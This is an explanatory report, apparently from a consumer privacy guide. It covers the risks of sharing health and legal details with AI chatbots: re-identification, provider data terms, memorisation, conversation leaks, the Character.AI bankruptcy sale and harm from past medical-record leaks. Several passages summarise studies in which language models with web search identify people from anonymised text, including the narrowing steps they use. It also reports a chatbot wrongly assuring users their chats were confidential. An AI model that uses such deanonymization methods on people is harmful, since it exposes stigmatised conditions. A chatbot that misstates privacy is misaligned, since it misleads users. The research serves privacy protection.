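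The multiplication treats the details as independent, but knowing one can change the chance of another. Most nurses are women of working age, so if 2% of residents are nurses, the share among 34-year-old women will be higher. If that share is 5%, the expected number rises to 0.94 and the chance that she is the only match falls to 39%. The share in opioid treatment also varies with age and may be different for nurses. A more careful calculation would use the share of 34-year-old women who are nurses, then the share of those nurses who are in treatment.

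Even when only one person matches a message, a stranger may not be able to find her. He has no public list of people in opioid treatment, so he can't use the last row of the table to search, and could at best narrow the message down to about 75 nurses. Her manager could identify her much more easily. If her hospital employs a tenth of the city's nurses, only seven or eight women there fit, and the manager may know which of them keeps asking for time off in the mornings. The manager would then learn about her addiction from the message.

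Some details narrow the list of candidates far more than others. If the nurse gave her full date of birth instead of her age, only about ten women in the city would match, even before she mentioned her job. Writing "in my thirties" would leave roughly ten times as many candidates as her exact age. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) cites an estimate from 2000 by the privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney that ZIP code, gender and date of birth together uniquely identify about 87% of Americans.

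### Finding a name with a language model

Re-identification means linking text without a name on it to a particular person. It once took a skilled investigator hours, but a language model with web search can now attempt it for a few dollars.

Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether a model could identify people from their online posts. They studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and asked a model to find the person online. It correctly named 226 of them (67%), and about nine in ten of the names it gave were right. Each search cost $1 to $4. These users were easier to find than most because they had chosen to link their posts to their real names.

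Wen and Li also used people with a public presence, starting with 822 who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit and linked to web pages about their work. A model wrote a fictional interview for each person, using facts from those pages but leaving out direct identifiers. The five best of the 15 model set-ups they tested identified 47.0% to 48.3% of the people. Three models identified 15% to 28% without searching the web, using only what they learned in training.

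Removing names often did not prevent identification. Wen and Li used standard software to mask names and places in a sample of 143 interviews in which at least one model had already identified the person. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them. A description of someone's role, their project and the years they worked on it can be distinctive even without a name.

Researchers identify a much smaller share of people when they use text that they did not build around people's public web pages. Wen and Li examined 1,250 real interviews about AI use that Anthropic had released with identifying details removed, and found 43 matches they could verify, or 3.4%. Lermen and colleagues named nine of 33 scientists from the same collection, but they had picked scientists who discussed their past research, which is often published under the researchers' names.

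*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing ordinary chatbot use. The researchers selected 30 ChatGPT conversations with private content, masked the names, email addresses and file paths, and gave all the conversations to a model with web search. The model identified one person. It used the place and institution to find a broad group, narrowed the group by role and research topic, and then used publications to reduce it to a few candidates. The dates of events in the chats matched one candidate's career. Most of the other conversations led only to a broad group.

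Identifying one person from 30 conversations is too small a result to give a reliable rate, and the successful case came from a research group with no more than 12 possible users. Still, it suggests that applying the 67% and 48% figures to the average patient would be badly misleading. In the successful cases, the text usually contained facts that also appeared online beside a name. A patient's symptoms rarely appear that way, but a patient who also describes her research or business may be much easier to find.

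Failed searches can put other people at risk. When the right person appeared in the search results but the model failed to identify them, it named someone else 81.6% of the time. If the text concerned addiction or a criminal charge, the person named could face the consequences of someone else's disclosure.

### Why a legal case is easier to trace

People who ask about a lawsuit often mention facts that appear in public records with their names. Most US courts keep a public docket, a list of the filings in a case, which normally names the parties. Suppose a woman tells an assistant that she slipped in a particular supermarket, sued the chain in her county in March and has a hearing on the 14th. Someone with access to the court's records can search for cases filed against that chain that month. There may be only one or two, and each will name the person suing.

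One lookup can identify the woman without the calculation used in the nurse example. The searcher does not need her age or job, or an estimate of how many people share them. A news report can likewise identify someone who describes the time, place and circumstances of an arrest. Once the searcher has the name, they can link it to everything else in the conversation, including facts missing from the court file, such as the woman's admission that she was looking at her phone when she fell.

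Wen and Li did not test court records, but their results suggest that a public record makes identification more likely. Once the right person appeared anywhere in the search results, the models identified them 91.2% of the time. Finding a page about the person was harder, and even the best set-up did so for only 53.3% of the interviews. Ordinary web searches do not reach many dockets because they sit behind search forms or fees, which gives some protection from a casual searcher but little from an opposing lawyer.

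Countries that remove names from published judgments offer more protection. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) cites a study that found language models were unlikely to re-identify people in well-anonymised Swiss court decisions. Models have improved since that study, and a newspaper may still have named the parties.

### Readers who do not need to search

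The provider usually does not have to work out who wrote a message, because it stores the conversation with the user's account. Some other companies can also link a conversation to a user. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports on 13 chatbot platforms that sent the title or text of conversations to outside tracking companies. On eight of these platforms, a single company could match the conversation to the email address the user had registered with.

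A provider may still be able to link people to their earlier chats after they switch to an anonymous service. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether a provider could match anonymous conversations to users it already knew by comparing subject matter and style. They limited false matches to at most 10% of people who were not among the known users. At that setting, the method correctly linked at least one conversation for about 10% of the known users in WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT logs, compared with 1% or less for random guessing.

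For programmers using AI coding tools, the figure was 50% to 75%, compared with 5% or less for random guessing, but that test had only about 30 known users. Programmers may return to the same project for weeks, which makes their conversations easier to connect. Asking about the same rare illness or court case from both a named and an anonymous account could create a similar link, but the researchers did not test those subjects separately.

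## Checking what a provider keeps and how it uses it

A provider already knows whose account a conversation belongs to, so users need to find out what it may do with the text. Providers spread their terms over several documents. In the US, a general privacy policy covers ChatGPT users, a separate notice applies if they connect medical records, and help pages contain many of the details. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated on 24 August 2026, applies instead in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. Business customers have their own contracts.

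The date on each document matters because the terms change often. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026) describes a US version of the policy dated 30 April 2026. OpenAI changed its *US privacy policy* again on 18 May and issued another version on 10 September. Anyone relying on a promise in a policy should save a dated copy.

A reader who has the right documents can check retention, deletion, training, human review, chat memory, advertising, connected accounts and disclosure to third parties, in that order.

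### Retention and deletion

A retention policy should state how long the provider keeps data and what event starts that period. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* first says the company keeps data for "as long as reasonably necessary", which would be too vague without the more specific terms that follow. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* sets no time limit for ordinary chats. They stay in the account, even if archived, until the user deletes them or an organisation's retention policy removes them.

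Users can check how long a provider takes to delete a chat and which copies it keeps. OpenAI removes a deleted chat from the user's view at once and from its systems within 30 days. However, it may keep a chat for security or legal reasons, such as a court order, and it doesn't delete a chat that it has already "de-identified and disassociated" from the account. Keeping de-identified chats is a privacy risk because health and legal details can identify someone even without a name.

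Uploaded files need a separate check because ChatGPT can save them to an area called Library, and deleting the chat does not delete that copy. A man who uploads a police report and then deletes the conversation may still have the report in his account.

### Training and human review

The terms should explain whether the provider trains on chats by default, how to opt out and which chats opting out doesn't cover. OpenAI may train on chats from personal accounts unless the user opts out. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) gave existing Claude users until 8 October 2025 to choose whether to allow training, and extended retention to five years for those who allowed it. Old chats, such as a conversation about a diagnosis, came under the new terms only if the user resumed them.

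*Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) quotes an OpenAI statement that a thumbs up or down may allow the company to train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Anyone who has opted out should therefore avoid rating answers about health or legal matters.

Users can check a provider's terms for the reasons staff may read a chat and whether contractors may do so too. OpenAI gives four reasons: investigating abuse or a security incident, providing support or fixing faults, handling legal matters, and improving its models. Opting out of training removes only the last reason. The company limits and logs access, but it asks users not to enter sensitive information they "would not want reviewed or used". Terms that do not mention human access are worse, because people may still read the chats.

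The table compares three services on these points. The ChatGPT column reflects OpenAI's terms in 2026, except for the entry on ratings. The Gemini column and the last two Claude entries come from Mireshghallah and Li's account of the terms in autumn 2025, so they need checking against the current terms. Users of Meta AI and Microsoft's Copilot can check the same points in those companies' terms.

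| What to check | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chats | Kept until the user deletes them | Up to five years if the user allows training | 18 months by default |
| Deleted chats | Removed within 30 days, with exceptions | Removed from back-end storage within 30 days | Up to two months, and up to six in backups |
| Training | Yes, unless the user opts out | The user's choice | Free users' chats, by default |
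| Chats the user has rated | May be used for training despite an opt-out (2025) | Kept for up to 10 years | Kept for up to three years, unlinked from the account |
| Chats picked out for safety or human review | May be kept longer, with no stated limit | Text for up to two years, safety scores for up to seven | Up to three years, even if the user deletes the chat |

The short retention periods apply only to chats that have not been rated or flagged. A user may not know that a safety system has flagged a conversation, and questions about overdoses or criminal charges could plausibly trigger a flag.

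### Memory, advertising and connected accounts

A user can check whether an assistant's chat memory saves facts without asking and whether the user can delete them. It is a bad sign if the only way to keep one subject out of memory is to turn memory off. In the donated histories that Zaman and Hoque studied, ChatGPT usually saved facts without being asked, but it also has a temporary mode that saves none. A user can instead put health conversations in a separate project and restrict memory to that project, as OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* describes.

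Advertising terms should say what the provider uses to choose an ad and what the advertiser learns. OpenAI began testing ads in the US on 9 February 2026, and they can appear on its Free and Go plans. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system uses the current conversation and, if personalisation is on, may also use past chats and memory. Turning personalisation off stops the use of past chats but not the current one. OpenAI does not share conversations with advertisers; it reports only totals such as views and clicks. But an advertiser that targets a certain kind of conversation can guess what someone who clicks on its ad was discussing.

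OpenAI doesn't place ads beside conversations about a user's sensitive health condition or what its *Ad policies* call "urgent legal jeopardy". But a passing reference does not necessarily count, and many legal questions are not urgent. The company also accepts ads from licensed US lawyers, including those who handle immigration and personal injury cases, so a woman who asks how to claim for a fall in a supermarket might see an ad for an injury lawyer, depending on how OpenAI's systems classify her question.

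Connected accounts let the assistant read information from another service, such as a calendar or a hospital's patient portal. A user can check whether the assistant asks before each use and what remains after the account is disconnected. Disconnecting an app stops ChatGPT from reading anything new, but chats that already used the app's data remain until the user deletes them, as OpenAI's *How chat retention works in ChatGPT* explains. Some connections also involve another company. When OpenAI launched its health feature, it used an intermediary called b.well to reach US medical records, so a user would need to check b.well's terms too.

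### Disclosure to third parties

The last thing to check is who else may receive the text and on what grounds. Most providers need outside companies to run their servers, so a list of such companies is no cause for alarm. It is more worrying if a provider reserves a broad right to decide for itself when to share the text.

OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* of 19 November 2026 allows the company to disclose personal data to comply with the law, to protect itself against legal liability, or if it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms. It may also disclose data as part of a business transaction. The May version of the US policy stated that this included bankruptcy, with users' data passing to a successor along with other assets. OpenAI says it doesn't sell personal data, but a user who trusts OpenAI could still have her chats end up with another company.

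Under OpenAI's May policy, administrators of a business account could read its users' content. OpenAI could also tell an employer that someone had opened a personal account with a work email address. A worker asking about a disability claim against her employer would be safer using neither kind of account.

### Ordinary, temporary, health and business chats

OpenAI treats the same message differently depending on where the user types it. The table compares four ways of using ChatGPT under the company's terms in late 2026.

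| | Ordinary chat | Temporary chat | Chat using connected health data | Business account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Until the user deletes it | A copy for up to 30 days | Chat until deleted; synced records for up to 30 days after disconnecting | The organisation's policy may apply |
| Training | Depends on the user's setting | None | None on synced records; chats depend on the user's setting | None by default |
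| Memory | Can use and create memories | Can use old memories but creates none | Chats can create memories; synced records cannot do so directly | The organisation can restrict it |
| Ads | On Free and Go plans | None | None beside sensitive health conversations | None |

A temporary chat is the simplest way to keep one question out of the chat history and out of training. But it isn't anonymous, and ChatGPT may use facts from memory unless the user chooses the unpersonalised version before starting. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* also warns that saving the conversation turns it into an ordinary one, which OpenAI may use for training if the user's setting allows it. If a custom version of ChatGPT sends data to an outside service, that service may keep it for longer than 30 days.

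Providers make stronger promises not to train on chats from business accounts, but these accounts give the organisation access to chats that the user may not want it to see. Large organisations can retrieve even temporary chats for 30 days through a compliance tool.

Retention promises to businesses can change too. Anthropic had agreed to keep none of some business customers' data, but from 9 June 2026 it required those customers to accept 30 days' retention to use its most capable models, according to 新智元's *OpenAI官宣：你的数据一字不留！Anthropic隔天松口：你可以自己保管* (2026), a Chinese technology report. Anthropic's reason was safety, since an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations on a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through, and each can look innocent until someone compares them. On 19 August OpenAI previewed a system that it said would do safety checks without keeping customers' data.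 A day later Anthropic said customers would be able to hold the 30 days of data in their own cloud storage. A clinic or law firm that chose a provider for its zero-retention terms would have had to review that choice twice in three months.

### Dedicated health features

A health feature lets an assistant use a user's medical records or fitness data when it answers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Perplexity each launched one between January and March 2026. In *The health AI agent rush*, Christakis compared the five products on 16 points. All five companies promised to store health conversations separately from other chats and not to train on health data. All five products were available only in the US.

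Christakis considers the promise not to train on health data narrower than it sounds. A company that keeps the data out of its main models' training may still use it to study or improve the product, and Amazon describes training on "abstracted patterns" that do not directly identify anyone. He also found that none of the companies encrypts conversations in a way that would stop its own staff from reading them. He measured the products against a demanding design that he had proposed himself, but a user can check most of these points in the companies' terms.

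US users on ChatGPT's personal plans can use its health feature to connect Apple Health, the Android equivalent and records from participating hospitals, then ask about them in any conversation. ChatGPT may also send unprompted updates, for example when a new test result arrives. OpenAI says it protects the connected data with additional encryption and deletes the data within 30 days of disconnection. It intends the feature for the user's own records and recommends a separate account or project for anyone else's, which matters to people who look after a parent or child.

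OpenAI has changed its promise about training on health data twice in less than a year. When ChatGPT Health launched in January, OpenAI excluded health conversations from training by default, according to Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026). On 23 July, it promised not to train on connected records, or on any conversation that used them, regardless of the user's settings. By 19 November, it had withdrawn the promise about conversations. It still does not train on the synced records, but unless the user turns off "Improve the model for everyone", it may train on chats that refer to the connected data and on content derived from that data.

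Suppose a woman connected her records in August and asked ChatGPT to explain a biopsy result. Under the July promise, OpenAI could not use that conversation for training. If she asks a follow-up question today with the training setting on, OpenAI can use the conversation. It still cannot train on the biopsy report in her synced records, but it can train on the answer that quotes and explains the report. The November notice makes no exception for people who connected their records under the July promise.

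Two other protections weakened in the same period. In July, OpenAI promised not to target ads using connected records or conversations that drew on them. The November notice repeats the promise only for the records, though the ban on ads beside sensitive health chats remains. In July, ChatGPT also asked for permission by default before using the records. It now follows the user's general setting for connected services, which defaults to "Allow low-risk actions". The stricter choices are "Always ask" and "Allow read actions", so the new default probably lets ChatGPT consult the records without asking.

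OpenAI says it may notify users of important changes to the notice but does not promise to, so users who relied on the July terms should check both settings. Before these changes, Christakis pointed out that companies can modify such policies at any time, and asked whether they would keep the promises they made at launch once they needed to make money.

### What the policies leave out

A provider's terms show what it allows itself to do with user data, which may be more or less than what it does. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, faced this limitation when she and her colleagues examined the privacy policies of six leading AI companies in a study published in autumn 2025. She described the findings in Healthcare Brew's *How safe are chatbots for health data?*

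King said the companies train on consumers' data by default but reveal very little about what happens to it before training. Microsoft was the most specific about trying to remove personal details from chats, and she thought it did not train on uploaded documents. Most of the companies say they do not train on business customers' data. Her team had no access to internal systems, so it could not tell whether any company follows its policy or protects users more than it discloses.

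She also explained why a promise to remove personal details is only partly reassuring. Software can find phone numbers and Social Security numbers because they have fixed formats. A sentence such as "I have a breast cancer diagnosis" has no fixed format, and the company must decide whether to remove the phrase, drop the conversation from the training data or leave it in. People describing their state of mind may not use any medical terms.

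The products have changed considerably since the study. OpenAI has released a tool for developers that removes personal details, although King could not tell whether the company uses it on its own training data. ChatGPT now has ads, and the new health features have their own terms. Transparency has improved less. Christakis found that four of the five health products described staff access vaguely or not at all, and that no company had submitted its security to independent checks.

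### How likely a model is to repeat someone's chat

King is concerned that a model may memorise personal details during training and repeat them to someone else. A model has memorised a passage of its training text if it can reproduce it. Training does not normally store a conversation in a form that anyone can look up, and each passage has only a slight effect on the model. But if the effect is strong enough, the model may complete the passage when a user supplies its opening words. A model that had memorised a man's account of his arrest could, in principle, continue it for a stranger.

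The risk depends on the stage of training. In pretraining, a model learns from a vast collection of text, mostly from the web. Mireshghallah and Li cite research suggesting that passages that appear fewer than four times at this stage pose no significant privacy risk, and a private chat would usually appear once. Developers use very varied text and go through it only a few times, so the model is unlikely to memorize a single passage.

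Memorisation is more of a concern for chats than for web pages, because developers commonly use conversations in fine-tuning, a later stage of training that adjusts how the model responds. Fine-tuning uses less text and repeats it more, and the model retains recent material more strongly. Mireshghallah and Li cite a study in which memorisation rose from 0–5% before fine-tuning to 60–75% after it. Those figures are not the odds that ChatGPT will repeat a particular user's message. The rate depends on how much text a developer uses, how often it repeats the text and what it filters out, and companies disclose little about any of these.

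The chance that a stranger will extract one person's chat from a model trained on it is probably very small, though no reliable figure exists. The stranger would need to find a prompt that produces the passage, then recognise that it is true and whom it concerns. The risk should be higher for text that appears many times, such as a witness statement pasted into dozens of conversations during revision. Opting out of training avoids the problem for chats started afterwards. Anyone who wants a particular person's conversation would still find it easier to get the provider's stored copy than to extract it from a model.

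### The case that collection and inference matter more

In their position paper *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, Mireshghallah and Li argue that researchers have concentrated on the wrong risks. A model may never reproduce a fragment it has memorised, but the provider holds the full transcript, which a breach, a court order or a change of terms can expose without involving the model. Models can also infer facts from harmless-looking text and gather scattered information about someone from the web, and neither requires memorisation.

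Mireshghallah and Li collected papers from eight leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and computer security between 2016 and 2025. They used GPT-4.1 to pick out 1,322 papers on AI privacy and sort them by the kind of incident each could help explain or prevent.

| Kind of incident | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A model reveals its training data | 48.4% |
| Chats leak through the provider or its terms | 43.6% |
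| A model infers personal facts from text or images | 5.8% |
| An assistant passes on private information while using documents or tools | 2.0% |
| A model gathers scattered public facts about someone | 0.2% |

The count supports the argument about inference better than the one about collection. Only 5.8% of the papers dealt with inference, and many of those predate today's language models. But 43.6% dealt with leaks of chats through the provider, so researchers have hardly neglected that topic. Mireshghallah and Li reply that most of this work concerns technical ways to avoid giving the provider readable data, such as computing on encrypted text or running a model on the user's own device. They argue that this work does little for people who use an ordinary chatbot and accept terms they have not understood.

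That reply is reasonable, but it can't be checked against the table, which puts encryption research and studies of consent in the same row. The count also probably understates work on consent and company policies, because lawyers and researchers who study how people use technology often publish outside the conferences it covers. The smallest shares are uncertain as well. Mireshghallah and Li checked 50 of the model's classifications and found 96% correct, but a 0.2% share is only about three of the 1,322 papers, and a sample of 50 would probably include none of them.

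A count of papers also can't show which risk harms more people. For someone deciding whether to send a diagnosis or an account of an arrest, the argument's stronger point is that a model might repeat a fragment, while the provider already has the complete transcript linked to the user's name.

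## Leaks and sales of conversations, and the harm to people with stigmatised conditions

A stored conversation can reach outsiders without a warrant or subpoena, and often without anyone breaking into the provider's systems. The user may publish it by mistake, an app may leave its database open, software in the browser may copy it, someone may log in with the user's password, or the provider may sell it with the rest of the business. All of these have happened except the sale, which is about to happen. Much less is known about what happened afterwards to the people in the conversations, so the best evidence of harm comes from leaks of clinic and insurance records.

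### Shared links and public feeds

An assistant's share button creates a web page with its own address, and anyone who has the address can read the conversation without logging in. If the provider lets search engines list the page, people who never received the link can find it too. In mid-2025, ChatGPT let users make shared chats discoverable this way. Fast Company Middle East's *Google could be reading your ChatGPT conversations. Concerned?* reports that a Google search for part of the standard link brought up thousands of chats. In some, people wrote about addiction, physical abuse or serious mental health problems. Many had shared the chat so that a friend, relative or colleague could read it.

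OpenAI then removed the option, calling it a "short-lived experiment", Morris (2025) reported in Fortune. But a researcher had saved nearly 100,000 of the chats, Cox (2025) reported in *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*. Removing a page from Google's results does not delete copies that people have already made. The saved chats ranged from requests for LinkedIn posts to relationship problems and what looked like the text of non-disclosure agreements. Nobody seems to have published a count of the health conversations among them.

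Other providers have made the same mistake. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that shared Claude chats were appearing in Google results, a year after Forbes had found the same problem. The problem had also affected xAI's chatbot, Grok. A shared link opens only one conversation, not the whole account, which limits the damage. But the conversation may be long, and someone who shared it to show the last answer may have forgotten what is at the top.

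Meta's AI app had a public feed where users could post their chats. In June 2025, Wired reported that people were posting medical questions, home addresses and details of pending court cases, apparently without realising that strangers could see them. Many of the posts make sense only if the person thought the chat was private, although users had to press a button to post, so Meta could say they had chosen to.

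### Exposed databases

Many chatbot apps come from small companies that pass the user's messages to a model made by OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The app's maker usually keeps its own copy of the conversation, so the user has to trust two companies, and the less familiar one may have weaker security.

In January 2026, 404 Media reported that an app called Chat & Ask AI had left about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users open to outsiders. The app's maker, Codeway, had set up its database so that almost anyone could register as an authorised user and read it. The researcher who found the fault examined a sample of about a million messages, which included questions about painless ways to die and requests for help with suicide notes, so the exposed material included evidence of mental illness. Codeway fixed the fault within hours of hearing about it. It is not publicly known whether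 anyone else had copied the data first. This is common with this kind of exposure, because a company that fails to secure a database may also fail to record who reads it.

### Browser extensions

A browser extension is a small program that adds a function to the browser, such as blocking ads. Some extensions can read every page the user opens. Encryption between the browser and the provider doesn't prevent this, because the extension can read the user's messages before the browser encrypts them and the answers after the browser decrypts them.

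In December 2025, the security company Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free Chrome extension with about six million users, was copying conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other assistants. The copying began with an update in July 2025, and browsers install such updates automatically. The extension intercepted traffic between the browser and the assistant and sent the questions and answers to its publisher's servers, even when the user had switched the VPN off. Koi found the same code in seven more of the publisher's extensions, bringing the total to more than eight million users. The publisher stated in its privacy policy that it shared browsing data with an affiliated data broker for marketing analysis.

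Koi warned that the conversations the extension collected would include medical questions. That is very likely, given how many people ask them, but Koi had analysed only the extension's code, not the conversations, so it could not count the health details or say who bought them.

### Stolen and shared accounts

Someone with a user's password can read the whole chat history, and criminals sell such passwords in bulk. The criminals collect passwords with infostealers, malicious programs that copy the logins saved in a victim's browser. In June 2023, the security company Group-IB reported finding ChatGPT logins from 101,134 infected devices for sale over the previous year. ChatGPT has many times more users now, so the figure is a poor guide to the current number. Group-IB did not open the accounts, so its report doesn't show whether the chats contained health details.

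Someone at home may also read a user's conversations, such as the partner who shared an account in the interviews by Kaleva and colleagues. No security company would record this as an incident, but it is probably the most common way for a conversation to reach someone who knows the user. A relative also needs no skill to identify the user.

### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI is an entertainment service where people talk to invented characters, not a general-purpose assistant. But some of its characters present themselves as therapists or doctors, and people told them about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The sale that followed is the clearest example so far of what can happen to private chats when a chatbot company fails.

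Two days after the filing, 40 US state attorneys general told the court that any sale needed protections for users (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). Later that month, the US Trustee, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, also raised concerns and called Character.AI's privacy policy "ambiguous" (Smalley, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, 2026). The policy allowed Character.AI to transfer personal information if the company was sold. Character.AI had updated the policy on 1 July, while it was already looking for a buyer.

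The Trustee's filing also quoted the chatbot's replies to users who asked whether their chats were private. The replies described the chatbot as "a safe, confidential space" and included a promise to share nothing without the user's permission. A chatbot generates answers about privacy the same way it generates its other answers, and they can contradict the policy that its maker relies on in court.

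The court ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser on how a sale would affect users. According to *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026), an announcement from Oregon's justice department, the Trustee chose Lucy Thompson, a data privacy specialist.

On 14 November, Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, as the opening bidder for the platform, at $10 million. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of its financial backer secret on commercial grounds.

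Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, examined the contract that Character.AI and the buyer signed on 16 November. The contract required a court order that let the chats move without anyone's further consent, freed the buyer from liability for earlier conversations, and placed no duties on the buyer that it had not accepted. Character.AI's promises in the contract about privacy and users' consent lapsed once the sale closed, and the buyer made no promises about what it would do afterwards.

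A week later, 42 attorneys general objected. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), the sale would include the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million registered to minors. Each chat came with the user's profile and IP address, and the company had also given risk scores to users it flagged. Under the proposed terms, the buyer could ignore the old privacy policy, refuse requests to delete data and resell the conversations. The states pointed out that the company had told users in that policy, "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". They asked the court to reject the terms and to require any sale to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data.

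Before the contract existed, Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley that a buyer would be bound by the old policy unless users agreed to a change. The two views may be compatible, since a duty imposed by law could still apply even if the contract doesn't repeat it. But users would be relying on a court or regulator to enforce it.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December. Its bid was worth more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. Disney separately agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's technology and for certain legal claims.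 The court is due to consider both deals on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

Character.AI says this is not a sale to a data buyer, because the new owner will keep the service running and users will keep their accounts and chats. It also says it will not transfer under-18s' accounts or any data associated with them. That meets one of the states' main demands, although it may not cover children who gave a false age or adults who wrote some of their chats as minors. For adults, the company says only that the buyer is committed to high privacy standards. The announcement mentions no limit on what the buyer may do with about 19 million accounts. The buyer is paying less than $2 per account, and that price includes the brand and the AI models.

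A bankruptcy court can approve a sale with stricter terms. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt, its co-founder and a non-profit institute bid $305 million for its customers' DNA data and agreed to new limits on how the data could be used, as Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Co-Founder, Former CEO Wins Auction for Genetic Data* (2025) reported. OpenAI's terms have also allowed for the transfer of user data in a bankruptcy. OpenAI may be unlikely to go bankrupt, but users can't know who will own their conversations in ten years.

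### Harm documented from chatbot leaks

Reports on leaks and sales of conversations show that strangers could read, and in some cases did read, accounts of addiction, abuse and suicidal thoughts. That exposure is a harm in itself. But the reports do not identify anyone who lost a job, an insurance policy or a relationship because a health conversation leaked, or anyone who was blackmailed with one.

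The lack of reported cases is reasonable evidence that mass extortion with leaked chats has not happened yet, because blackmailers have to tell victims what they hold, and the police and the press would soon hear of a campaign against thousands of people. It is only weak evidence that discrimination has not happened, since an employer who turns down an applicant after reading about her depression has every reason to keep quiet.

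### Harm documented from other health leaks

The closest comparison is Vastaamo, a Finnish company that ran psychotherapy clinics. A hacker stole its patient database in 2018, including therapists' notes on what patients said in sessions. In autumn 2020, he demanded 40 bitcoin, then worth over €400,000, from the company. When it did not pay, he began publishing records in batches. He then emailed patients and threatened to publish their notes unless they paid €200 in bitcoin within 24 hours, or €500 after that.

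The leak affected about 33,000 people. In April 2024, a Finnish district court sentenced Aleksanteri Kivimäki to six years and three months in prison. It found him guilty of more than 9,200 counts of spreading private information and nearly 21,000 of attempted blackmail, but only 20 of completed blackmail. Few victims seem to have paid, and paying could not have helped much, because the whole database had already been online for a time. The BBC reported that a lawyer for the victims had heard from families whose relatives killed themselves after the leak. The convictions did not cover those deaths, and it would be hard to prove what part the leak played in any of them.

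Like the Vastaamo records, chat histories contain intimate details in readable text and are stored with an email address that a blackmailer can write to. They are less reliable, because people also ask on behalf of relatives or make things up, and most conversations would be useless for blackmail. But with a language model, a blackmailer can now sort through millions of them for the few worth using, as Zaman and Hoque did for research.

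Criminals already use people's medical conditions to choose whose records to leak. In 2022, hackers stole data on 9.7 million current and former customers of the Australian health insurer Medibank, which refused to pay a ransom. The hackers then started with the records they thought would cause the most shame, publishing a "naughty list" of customers whose claims included treatment for addiction, mental illness or HIV, followed by a file of claims related to pregnancy terminations.

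In 2012, a man who opposed abortion broke into the website of the British Pregnancy Advisory Service, a charity that provides abortions. He copied the details of about 10,000 people who had contacted it and threatened to publish their names. The police arrested him before he published them, and a court jailed him for 32 months. Many of those people had only asked for information, much as someone might ask a chatbot. A woman whose partner or family would punish her for an abortion could be in danger if they saw such a list. In some US states, she or the people who helped her may also face legal consequences.

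The best evidence on violence against people with HIV covers those whose status became known in any way, including through their own disclosure. Zierler and colleagues (2000) surveyed 2,864 Americans in treatment for HIV and found that 20.5% of the women, 11.5% of the men who had sex with men and 7.5% of the other men had been physically harmed since their diagnosis. Nearly half of those harmed gave their HIV status as a cause. The data come from the 1990s, before treatment made HIV a manageable condition, so the rates may well be lower today. They still show that the most dangerous person to read a conversation can be a partner or relative, a risk that studies of hackers and data brokers tend to leave out.

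Fear of exposure can also keep people from treatment. Katz and colleagues (2013) reviewed 75 studies of people with HIV in 32 countries and found that stigma made them less likely to take their medicine consistently, partly because they were trying to hide their condition. This evidence about stigma in general makes it plausible that patients avoid care after a leak, but it doesn't measure how many do.

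### Harm that is only feared

Some people worry that insurers or employers will buy chat histories. Koi showed that a company affiliated with a data broker collected conversations, but nobody has shown that an insurer used such conversations to refuse a customer. US law also limits what health insurers could gain from them, because these insurers generally can't refuse people or charge them more for an existing condition. Life and disability insurers often can, so applicants for those policies have more to lose.

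US law also generally forbids employers to dismiss someone for having HIV or a history of depression, but it helps only workers who can show that this was the reason. Another possible harm, misuse of the Character.AI chats by their buyer, has not happened, and the sale has not yet closed.

### Why victims may not find the source

Vastaamo's patients knew where the leak came from because the blackmailer told them, but someone harmed by a leaked chat might never find out that the chat was the source. An extension copies text without any sign on the screen, and a thief who logs in to read a chat history may change nothing. Laws that require companies to report breaches help only if the company notices the breach and can work out whom to tell, which is difficult when the leaked text has no name on it.

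Leaks become harder to trace as time passes. Nearly two years passed between the theft at Vastaamo and the emails to its patients. A man refused life insurance in 2028 would have little reason to think of a browser extension he removed in 2025. His clinic, his pharmacy and perhaps a former partner also know his diagnosis, and any of them could have disclosed it. Even if he suspects the chatbot, complaining could reveal his condition to more people, so some victims who could trace the leak will stay silent. The small number of documented cases is therefore a minimum, and there is no good way to estimate the true number.

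### Rating a disclosure

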